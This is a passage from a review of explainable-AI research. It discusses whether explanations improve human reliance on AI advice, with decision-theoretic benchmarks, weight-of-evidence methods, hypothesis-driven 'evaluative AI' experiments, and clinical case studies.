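Several experiments have found that explanations lead people to follow AI advice more often without judging it any better. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected how often people correctly switched to the AI's answer (RAIR), but had no significant effect on how often they correctly kept their own answer when the AI was wrong (RSR). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points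 with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations by a language model substantially raised reliance when the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. That last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves a little less weight.

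All these measures score reliance in hindsight, by whether the AI turned out to be right. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, objects to this in a blog post on explainable AI. If someone correctly works out that the AI is more likely to be right than she is, follows it, and the AI turns out to be wrong, most researchers would record over-reliance. A loan officer who cannot tell in which of the 35 disagreements the AI is right does best to accept its advice every time, since it is right in 20 of them. He would then be right in 75 cases overall, five more than on his own, but his over-reliance would be 100% and his RSR 0.

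Measuring the ratios also requires people to decide before they see the advice, which changes how they behave. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to a preliminary decision first. An RAIR measured this way may not apply to a bank whose software shows the recommendation as soon as the officer opens the file.

### What the best possible reasoner would gain

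In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025, revised 2026) propose judging an explanation against what it could have achieved. They ask researchers to write down the decision that the explanation should improve. A decision has four parts. The *state* is the uncertain fact that the result depends on, such as whether a patient has a disease. The *actions* are the available choices. The *utility* is a numerical score for how good each action is in each state. The *signal* is everything the person can see when deciding, which may include the features of the case, the model's prediction and an explanation. Researchers also need to know how often each signal occurs together with each state.

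The *rational benchmark* is the average utility of an ideal reasoner who knows all of this. For every signal, the reasoner works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

R(V) = average over signals *v* of [ the highest expected utility of any action, given *v* ].

Someone who sees no signal can only choose the action that is best on average. The value of a signal is how much it raises the benchmark. Nobody who sees the same signal can beat that benchmark on average, so it shows how much room for improvement there was.

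In one of their examples, a doctor has to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, and one that finds nothing is worth 0. Skipping the biopsy is worth some number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient is ill. A biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is above this number, which is high for a patient who badly wants to avoid the procedure.

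Suppose that 30% of such patients have the disease, and that a signal raises this probability to 80% for a quarter of them. For the other three quarters it must fall to 13.3%, because the average must stay at 30% (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.133 = 0.3). Suppose also that skipping the biopsy is worth 0.5 to one patient. Without the signal, a biopsy is worth 0.3 to her on average, so she should skip it and get 0.5. With the signal, she has the biopsy when the probability is 80% and skips it otherwise, which gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575, so the signal is worth 0.075 to her.

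The same signal is worth nothing to a patient who values skipping the biopsy at 0.85, because even an 80% chance of disease wouldn't persuade him to have it. It is also worth nothing to a patient who values skipping at 0.1, because she would have the biopsy even with a 13.3% chance of disease. It is worth the most, 0.125, to a patient who values skipping at 0.3. Without the signal, that patient has no reason to prefer either option.

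The information is the same in all four cases, and only the patients' outcome preferences differ. The Brier score would not show the difference, because it improves from 0.21 to about 0.13 for every patient if the doctor reports the right probabilities.

Evaluators often don't know the utilities. Doctors, for instance, may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every possible threshold between one action and the other. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about that state. The method works less well for judging a single signal by its worst case. The worst-case value is zero in the biopsy example, and for any other signal that always leaves some doubt, because a patient could always have a threshold at which the signal would not change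 her decision.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

SHAP, LIME and similar methods compute an explanation from the features of a case and the model's output. The ideal reasoner already has both, and they determine the explanation, so it can't change the probability the reasoner assigns to any state or the action it chooses. Hullman and colleagues prove this using the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing a signal can never make it more informative. In the lender's formula, anyone who knows the applicant's income and debt, the average applicant's figures and the weights can work out the −2 and −3. The model's prediction adds nothing for the ideal reasoner either, because the model computed it from the same features.

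An explanation of this kind can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal, as everyone does. Some people can't take in all the features. A loan officer with forty figures and ten minutes to decide may learn more from being told which three mattered. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the prediction. An officer who sees that a refusal rests on an old debt, and knows that the applicant has paid it off, has good reason to overrule it. Both officers need some knowledge of lending. A person who doesn't know how the features relate to repayment can't judge the prediction or the explanation, and would need to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

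*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld found that, even with explanations, a person and an AI rarely do better together than either does alone. Hullman and colleagues disagree that verification is necessary. They argue that telling people how often a model is right may lead them to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak, even though it doesn't let them verify any particular answer. They seem right, although the explanations that Fok and Weld criticise, mostly lists of important features, don't include this information.

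The theorem applies to someone who sees everything the model saw, but an applicant who doesn't know which figures the lender holds can learn a great deal from an explanation. If the loan officer knows something the model doesn't, such as that the applicant has a new job, a benchmark based on the model's features alone is too low. Hullman and colleagues test for this by checking whether people's own decisions would improve the ideal reasoner's score.

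They then define three values. The patient who values skipping the biopsy at 0.5 can illustrate them if we assume that the signal contains everything the features reveal about her disease.

The *theoretic value* is the difference between the benchmark with the features and the benchmark without a signal, here 0.575 − 0.5 = 0.075. If it is small, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations, because even someone who used the features perfectly would gain little.

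The *human-complementary value* is the gain that remains after accounting for what people already know. Suppose doctors without AI order a biopsy for 20% of these patients, and 70% of the patients they biopsy have the disease. Their decisions are worth 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54 on average, which leaves 0.035 to gain. Researchers can estimate this remaining gain before they show anyone an explanation.

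The *behavioural value* of an explanation is how much better people do in an experiment when they have the explanation than when they have everything except it. If doctors who see the model's prediction average 0.55, and those who also see an explanation average 0.56, the behavioural value is 0.01, which is more than a quarter of the 0.035 that was available. The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people start out worse than someone with no signal at all. Hullman and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants the base rate might have helped as much. The meals experiment had this problem, since people without AI were right 46% of the time, and always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time.

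In a demonstration with chest X-rays, the images contained information worth about 0.12 beyond what the human decisions already included, and the explanations alone provided little of it. The demonstration used a rule applied to radiologists' reports in place of actual human decisions, so its result is more useful for understanding the method than for understanding how doctors decide.

### Two experiments reanalysed

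Hullman and colleagues applied the framework to two published experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The utility was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the behavioural value is the gain in accuracy.

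| Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar reviews as examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

(For the book and beer reviews, the last column gives the lowest and highest gain among the four kinds.)

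The framework accounts for the contrast between the two tasks. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews on their own, so they had a lot to gain from help. Most people can already tell whether a review is favourable, and the explanations added almost no information to their own judgements. Even explanations written by experts had no effect. Hullman and colleagues say that their analysis would have predicted this failure before the experiment. That is plausible, but they knew the results when they did the analysis, and two experiments are a small test.

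The random heatmap highlighted ten words picked by chance, so it could not show why the model had reached its verdict. It still raised accuracy by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real heatmap, and the two intervals overlap. The coloured words may have made the AI look more credible, so that people followed it more, or they may have made people read more carefully. In either case, a gain in accuracy does not prove that people learned anything from an explanation's content. Experiments therefore need a meaningless explanation as a control, just as drug trials need a placebo.

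In a third demonstration, an auditor had to find out whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described features inside the model. The ideal reasoner gained almost nothing from seeing more than three of them, while the simulated auditor kept improving up to five, with a gain of 0.04. But the auditor was another language model, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would do.

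### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many experiments. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

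People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the average effect was −0.25 with explanations (142 effect sizes) and −0.21 without them (228 effect sizes). Compared with people alone, it was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that also found no significant difference between AI help with and without explanations.

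Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time on fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They recommend that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI.

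This is stronger advice than the evidence supports. The analysis compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and systems. An average near zero could also hide some explanations that help and others that harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on things such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to find out. The result does rule out that adding an explanation reliably improves decisions regardless of its kind.

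A newer analysis suggests the opposite on one measure. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and the October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better overall than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). But people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). They call this finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and systems that explain themselves may differ in other ways. People can also do better than they would alone just by following a stronger model more often, as the loan officer did in the example of the 100 cases.

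Some individual experiments have found large benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) gave domain experts real tasks from their work, with either a prediction alone or a prediction and a heatmap. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was one fifth of the rate without them. An expert who knows what a defect looks like can quickly check a highlighted spot, which would fit Hullman and colleagues' account of how explanations help. Students and online workers judging unfamiliar material have less knowledge to check an explanation against.

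### Goals without an answer key

Every measure in this section except ratings and predictions of the model requires a known right answer, and the decision-theoretic framework also requires a stated utility. Ordinary decisions don't always reveal the right answer. If a doctor skips a biopsy, nobody may learn whether the patient was ill, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Experiments on past loans therefore tend to leave out the applicants whose refusals most need checking.

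Explanations are often harder to score when they are meant to help someone contest a decision. If an applicant suspects that the lender recorded her debt wrongly, the state is her true debt, the actions are to object or not, and a bank statement shows which action is right. But if she thinks it is unfair to judge people by their postcode, no dataset contains the right answer. One could use the ruling of a court or ombudsman instead, but if rulings usually favoured lenders, an explanation that persuaded her to drop a just complaint would score well.

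One can measure what people learned from an explanation by testing them later without it, but it is hard to choose what to test. Hullman and colleagues discuss a developer who uses explanations to understand what a model has learned. One could reward her for identifying the concepts inside the model or for building a better model afterwards. They find the second test more convincing because it shows a practical benefit, but a scientist who only wants to understand the model would choose the first.

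A stated utility can also be wrong. In Hullman and colleagues' example of recourse, the score depends only on how close the applicant's new figures bring her to the result she wants. Earning €10,000 more and paying off €6,700 of debt then count as equally good, although the nurse without savings and the owner of a second car would disagree. The framework can account for how hard each change is for the applicant, so the flaw is in the example, but it shows how easily a researcher can leave out outcome preferences when defining the utility without asking the people concerned.

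One reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about the paper, pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a tool she can't review, so an explanation could be worth having even if it made her decisions slightly worse. Another argued that subjecting people to an unexplained decision fails to respect them as persons. The same reader imagined a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure, and who grants the loan for that reason. If the only measure is repayment, the explanation may have made his decision worse. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly, but replied that most research on explanations fails to state a clear goal even where one is available. That reply is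 fair for decisions about biopsies or fake reviews. But the explanation changed what the loan officer was trying to achieve, and judging his decision by a utility fixed beforehand can only count that change as a mistake.

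## Is it better to test the user's own hypotheses than to recommend an answer?

Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which he also calls hypothesis-driven decision support, as an alternative to recommending an answer and defending it. The user names a possible answer, the system shows evidence for and against it, and the user keeps the answer, drops it or tries another.

In Miller's example, a doctor looks at a picture of a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights three likely ones without saying which is most likely. The doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, to examine first. The system lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for this diagnosis. It lists the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma,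 or ask how the evidence for the two compares. She makes the diagnosis herself, using the evidence and whatever else she knows.

The design follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of how people work out what is going on, which he called *abductive reasoning*. They notice something surprising, think of possible causes, and look for evidence that makes each cause more or less likely. They accept the best-fitting cause for now and reconsider if new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found much the same when they studied experts at work. The experts used intuition to narrow down the options, then checked the remaining ones one at a time.

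A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a system has to work out why the system gave it, as well as what is wrong with the patient. Evaluative AI keeps her attention on the patient's symptoms, although she still has to judge whether the system's evidence is good. Miller also doesn't want to suppress intuition, and cites a 2003 study of diagnosis in gastroenterology in which intuition did significantly better than working through hypotheses methodically. Leaving room for intuition is one way evaluative AI differs from cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see a recommendation but still explains only the recommended answer.

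Testing hypotheses this way takes effort, which is partly why Miller proposes it only for infrequent, higher-stakes decisions that leave time to explore. He admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that they may prefer a simple recommendation to the extra work. He replies that they will at least control what they look at, and that they would follow this process anyway.

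### Putting a number on the evidence

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs some way to measure it. One candidate is the *weight of evidence*, an idea that goes back to Peirce and that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, brought it into XAI. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, it is

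weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ].

P(*x* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true. The weight is positive if the feature is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common in both cases.

Suppose the loan officer hypothesizes that the applicant will repay. The applicant has had the same job for three years, as have 60% of the people who repay and 20% of those who default, so the ratio is 3. Her debt is high, as it is for 10% of the people who repay and 40% of those who default, so the ratio is 0.25. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, 1.10 and −1.39, and they add up to −0.29.

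Bayes' rule then says how far to move from the *prior odds*, the odds before anyone looked at the features:

log of the new odds = log of the prior odds + total weight of evidence.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios. If the prior odds are even, the new odds are 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is a 43% chance that she will repay.

Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), add a multiplier for each feature, so the total also reflects how important the user thinks that feature is. If the officer sets the multiplier for debt to zero, only the job counts, and the odds are 3, or a 75% chance. If he sets it to one half, the odds are 1.5. In the paper's example, a clinician ignores the dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, although the model gives it a large weight.

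The officer has a good reason to choose zero if he knows that the applicant has paid off the debt and the record is out of date. But if the debt is real and he just thinks lenders give debt too much weight, the 75% is no longer a sound estimate, because defaulters still have high debts four times as often as people who repay.

The prior odds matter just as much. If nine in ten applicants repay, the prior odds are 9, the new odds are 6.75, and the chance of repayment is 87%. She will probably repay, even though the evidence on balance is against it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see an advantage in separating the evidence from the prior odds, as their measure does, because people tend to neglect base rates. However, when they tried it on ten people who worked with machine learning, seven struggled to understand and use prior probabilities, and most ignored or misused them. The participants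 could still answer questions with the tool, though two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature.

### When the weights do not add up

Adding the weights gives an exact result only if the features are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Among people who repay, knowing someone's debt must not help predict how long she has had her job, and the same must hold among people who default.

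Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant's credit card is near its limit, and that this is true of exactly the people with high debts. By itself, the card also has a ratio of 0.25. It adds no information to the debt, but a system that adds its weight anyway will cut the odds from 0.75 to 0.19 and the chance of repayment from 43% to 16%. If the officer then corrects the system by setting the weight of the debt to zero, the system still counts the same fact against her through the card, so the odds only go back up to 0.75.

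The system can calculate the weights exactly by weighing each feature given the ones it has already counted. If it counts the debt first, the card gets a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. But if it counts the card first, the card gets the whole weight and the debt gets none. The total is the same in either order, but the order decides which of the two the officer sees as evidence against the applicant. Many systems also lack the probabilities this method needs. Le and colleagues used a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that assumes independence.

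With three or more hypotheses, adding the weights can fail even if that assumption holds for each of them. Suppose house prices can be low, medium or high, and the age and quality of houses are unrelated within each price group. The houses that are "not medium" are a mixture of cheap and expensive ones. In that mixture, new houses tend to be well built, because both features are typical of expensive houses. Age and quality are therefore not independent when "medium" is false, so adding their weights gives the wrong total for "medium".

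Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose a different method, which uses a graph whose arrows show how pieces of evidence and hypotheses support or attack each other. In their medical example, arrows lead from symptoms such as fever and cough to diagnoses such as pneumonia and asthma, and from the diagnoses to treatments. Each item and arrow has a starting weight, and a formula computes each item's final strength, taking into account its supporters and attackers. If every item starts at 0.5, antivirals and antibiotics each have a final strength of 0.40 and a bronchodilator has 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument.

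The graph handles a chain from symptom to diagnosis to treatment, which a simple list of features can't. But a strength of 0.40 is not a 40% chance that antivirals will work, so the numbers are harder to check against experience than the loan officer's ratios. Yin and colleagues also don't know whether a small change in the weights could change the ranking. Another problem is that a ranking with a clear winner looks like a recommendation. Yin and colleagues reply that it only expresses the system's preferences given the evidence, but Miller himself warned in 2023 that people may fixate on the most likely option if a system shows them probabilities.

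Few systems of this kind exist, and some have never been tested with users. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a web tool in which the user uploads a picture of a skin lesion, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees the weight of evidence for visual features of the lesion. With only seven such features, the model did as well as an image classifier that uses 2,048. However, one version of the tool finds its features without human labels and calls them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on, so the doctor has to guess what they mean from example pictures.

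*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets doctors correct the evidence behind a diagnosis. It first predicts seven features that dermatologists already use, such as streaks, and then derives the likely diagnoses from them. If the doctor thinks a prediction is wrong, she can change it, and the list of diagnoses updates. In the paper's demonstration, melanoma appears on the list only after such a correction. The doctor can also mark a suspicious area, add a diagnosis or move a piece of evidence from "for" to "against". Zheng and colleagues planned to test the prototype with dermatologists but had not yet done so.

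### Two experiments with different results

Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and spread 100 points over the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers picked the houses so that the model's predictions were wrong for half of them.

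One group saw the model's answer with the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence but wasn't told the answer or which price the evidence was about. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but not the model's answer.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
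| Only the evidence for the hidden answer | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

(For the two groups that did not see the answer, the last two columns measure how often people happened to agree or disagree with it.)

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. More impressively, its members were better at telling when the model was right, which explanations in the experiments described earlier usually did not help people do. They agreed with the model on 76% of the houses where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. People who saw the model's answer could hardly tell the difference, agreeing with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong.

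The result depends heavily on how often the model was wrong, though. Compared with a recommendation, the hypothesis-driven design lowered agreement with the model by 6.6 percentage points where the model was right and by 20.6 points where it was wrong. That is a net benefit with a model that is wrong half of the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, recommendations would produce more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if every avoided mistake turned into a correct answer. The Brier scores are also poor in absolute terms. Someone who always put 50% on her chosen price would have scored 0.25, better than the average of any group.

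It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The hypothesis-driven group had no recommendation, but it also had evidence about three prices, while the other groups had evidence about only one. A fourth group with a recommendation and evidence about all three prices would have separated the two explanations.

In a smaller experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence for all three prices mentioned it more often than the others, and some noticed that two prices had about equally strong support. But for one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and everyone chose medium. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. The evidence comes from the same model that would have made the recommendation, so hiding the recommendation does not protect people from the model's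 mistakes.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. In the study, 375 people in Germany saw 20 characteristics of a person, such as age, education and smoking, and judged how likely it was that the person's income was above the median. Each participant judged four people and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The model, a simple statistical one called logistic regression, was right in 15 of the 20 cases. The evaluative group had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

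| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the evaluative group may have come last by chance. In that group, 57 of 91 people (63%) opened the evidence in every round. Kornowicz takes this as a sign of superficial engagement, although it also means that most of them looked every time. When he asked participants afterwards how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they had judged, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. He suspects that people with AI left some of the thinking to it, whether or not it recommended an answer.

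The results most likely differ because of the number of possible answers. In Kornowicz's task, an income was either above the median or not, so evidence against one answer was evidence for the other. Participants who saw a recommendation with its evidence already had everything the evaluative group could get by pressing buttons. With three possible prices, the hypothesis-driven group had information that the other groups lacked. Miller criticized recommendations for leaving out comparisons between the other options, and Kornowicz's task had no other options to compare.

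The quality of the model probably mattered too. Disagreeing with the model helped much more often in the house-price experiment than in Kornowicz's, where the model was right three times out of four. Kornowicz also had only four estimates per person and planned his sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so he could have missed an effect as small as the one Le and colleagues found, though his averages show no sign of one. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show that hypothesis-driven support is better than no support, a comparison that Kornowicz did make.

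The way the two studies calculated the evidence is a less likely cause. Kornowicz used SHAP rather than the weight of evidence, but Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that such methods are equivalent for logistic regression. Neither study tested the proposal in the setting it was meant for, since the participants were lay people with a few pounds at stake and nobody was accountable for the result.

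### How much evidence is enough?

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) argue that two designs can lead to equally accurate decisions but affect people differently. They base this on two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity and criterion.

Suppose an analyst has to decide which files match a suspect. Her *hit rate* H is the share of true matches that she accepts, and her *false alarm rate* F is the share of non-matches that she accepts. A function Z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Then

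sensitivity *d′* = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion *c* = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

If she accepts 84% of the true matches and 16% of the non-matches, her sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her criterion is 0. A colleague who accepts 50% of the true matches and only 2.3% of the non-matches has a sensitivity of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a criterion of 1. They are equally good at telling matches from non-matches, but the colleague wants more evidence before he accepts a match.

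Benk and Miller gave 290 people puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a certain theme was present among the words. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. A simulated AI, built from answers GPT-4 had given in advance, was right 70% of the time. Of the five groups, one worked without AI, one explored evidence without a recommendation, and three got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations.

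The groups differed in their criteria but not significantly in Brier score or sensitivity. Without AI, the estimated criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19 on its own, by 0.21 with the exploration tool, and by 0.34 with an explanation. In the hypothesis-driven group it was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. That group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

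Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. In signal detection theory, however, any criterion other than 0 is a bias towards one answer, and by that standard the people without AI were the most biased. Suppose their sensitivity was 1. With a criterion of 1.16, they would have found 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly reported 5% of those that were absent. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would change these figures to 37% and 9%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. (The experiment found no significant gain of this kind.)

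Whether a lower threshold is worse depends on how bad the person considers each kind of mistake. With a sensitivity of 1 and themes present half of the time, 1.16 is the best threshold if a false alarm is about 3.2 times as bad as a miss, and 0.82 is the best if it is about 2.3 times as bad. A threshold that drops because of the screen layout is worrying for an analyst whose false alarms send innocent people to trial. For a doctor who decides which moles to examine more closely, a miss is much worse than a false alarm, so both thresholds are far too high.

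Benk and Miller have a better argument than the word "bias" suggests. Mistakes had the same consequences for all five groups, so the way the system presented its help should not have changed people's standards, but it did. An analyst should set her standard of proof by judging what is at stake. This is a sound objection to a shift that people don't notice, but it does not show that their standard without AI was right.

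The results also support the hypothesis-driven design less clearly than Benk and Miller suggest. Its estimated effect on the criterion differs by only 0.10 from that of a plain recommendation, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the two designs may not differ. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. The participants were lay people with varying knowledge of word puzzles, though, and forensic analysts with years of training could behave differently.

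### Doctors with and without time to explore

Two studies tested related ideas with medical professionals. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 doctors and other providers on emergencies involving injured children. Each participant listened to 12 cases based on real ones and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each case lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering. In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display collected the important findings as they came in, and in half of the cases it also gave recommendations at the end, 75% of which were correct.

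With findings and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). With findings alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was also not significant (odds ratio 1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so these results don't establish that adding recommendations works better than showing findings alone.

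The timing of the answers is another reason to doubt that the recommendations improved accuracy. Many participants settled on their final answer before the recommendation appeared, when both displays had shown the same kind of information. These early answers were correct 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with findings alone, a difference the recommendations can't have caused. Accuracy also didn't detectably depend on whether the recommendation was right, which is odd if people did better by following good advice.

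The study provides little evidence against evaluative AI as Miller describes it, since he means it for people with time to explore, and the display summarised findings without sorting them into evidence for and against a hypothesis. The results do suggest that recommendations can be useful after a doctor has made a first decision. Several doctors said that a recommendation that contradicted theirs made them stop and think. Others ignored the recommendations, and some worried about legal trouble if they overruled one.

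The other study took place in a Norwegian hospital, where clinicians had more time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a team for 18 months as it developed a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want to know how the model worked. Asking the clinicians produced nothing useful, so the team showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

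For the first infant, the clinicians and the system both rated the risk as low, and nobody asked any questions. For the second, the clinicians were slightly worried but the system predicted a risk of 1%, and a specialist asked whether she could see what the prediction was based on. The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another infant by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the sign. The developers then built a graph that shows the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that clinicians could go straight to the suspicious moments and judge for themselves. For the third infant, the predicted risk rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

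Sporsem and colleagues see this as evaluative AI, because the clinicians tested the prediction against their own assessment. Unlike Miller's design, this system gives a single verdict and no evidence against it. In both, the user starts with her own hypothesis and can examine the material behind the system's output. This worked because the clinicians could recognise signs of cerebral palsy. The people judging house prices had no comparable skill for catching deceptive evidence.

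The study covered nine infants and three clinicians, and the team could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The study therefore shows how experts used the graph, but can't show that their decisions improved. The eighth infant was the most informative case. The clinicians had judged the risk of cerebral palsy to be low, but the system then put it at 76%. The specialist wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and carried out a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely. Whether their added concern was justified depends on the child's diagnosis, which clinicians can usually make with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old.

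## What does it take for a person and a system to build an explanation together?

Evaluative AI lets the loan officer choose which hypothesis to examine, but it shows him the same evidence whether or not he understood the last screen. In the Norwegian hospital, the developers adapted the explanations. In *co-construction*, the system does some of the adapting during the conversation, and explainer and explainee both shape what the explanation is about and how it proceeds.

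### Monitoring and scaffolding

*What is Missing in XAI So Far?* (Schmid and Wrede, 2022) describes a framework for co-construction that Wrede and others proposed a year earlier. In this framework, the explainer does both *monitoring* and *scaffolding*. Monitoring means watching for signs that the explainee does or doesn't understand, and updating a *partner model*, the explainer's estimate of what the explainee has understood so far. Scaffolding means fitting the help to that estimate. The term comes from research on how parents teach children. The parent does the parts of a task that the child can't manage yet, leaves the rest to the child, and helps less as the child improves.

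Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her, and the system answers that her debt is too high. If she asks what counts as debt, she needs a definition. If she replies that she owes only €12,000, she understands the answer but disputes the lender's figure. Nobody could have predicted from her age and education which reply she would give.

Many systems instead personalise explanations from a fixed profile, which might record that she is a layperson and likes short texts. Schmid and Wrede call this inadequate because a person's understanding changes at every step. That is a good argument about understanding, but whether she has savings and how much she minds extra shifts will not change between two sentences. A system that monitored only her understanding would never detect these facts, so a profile that recorded her outcome preferences would still be useful alongside monitoring.

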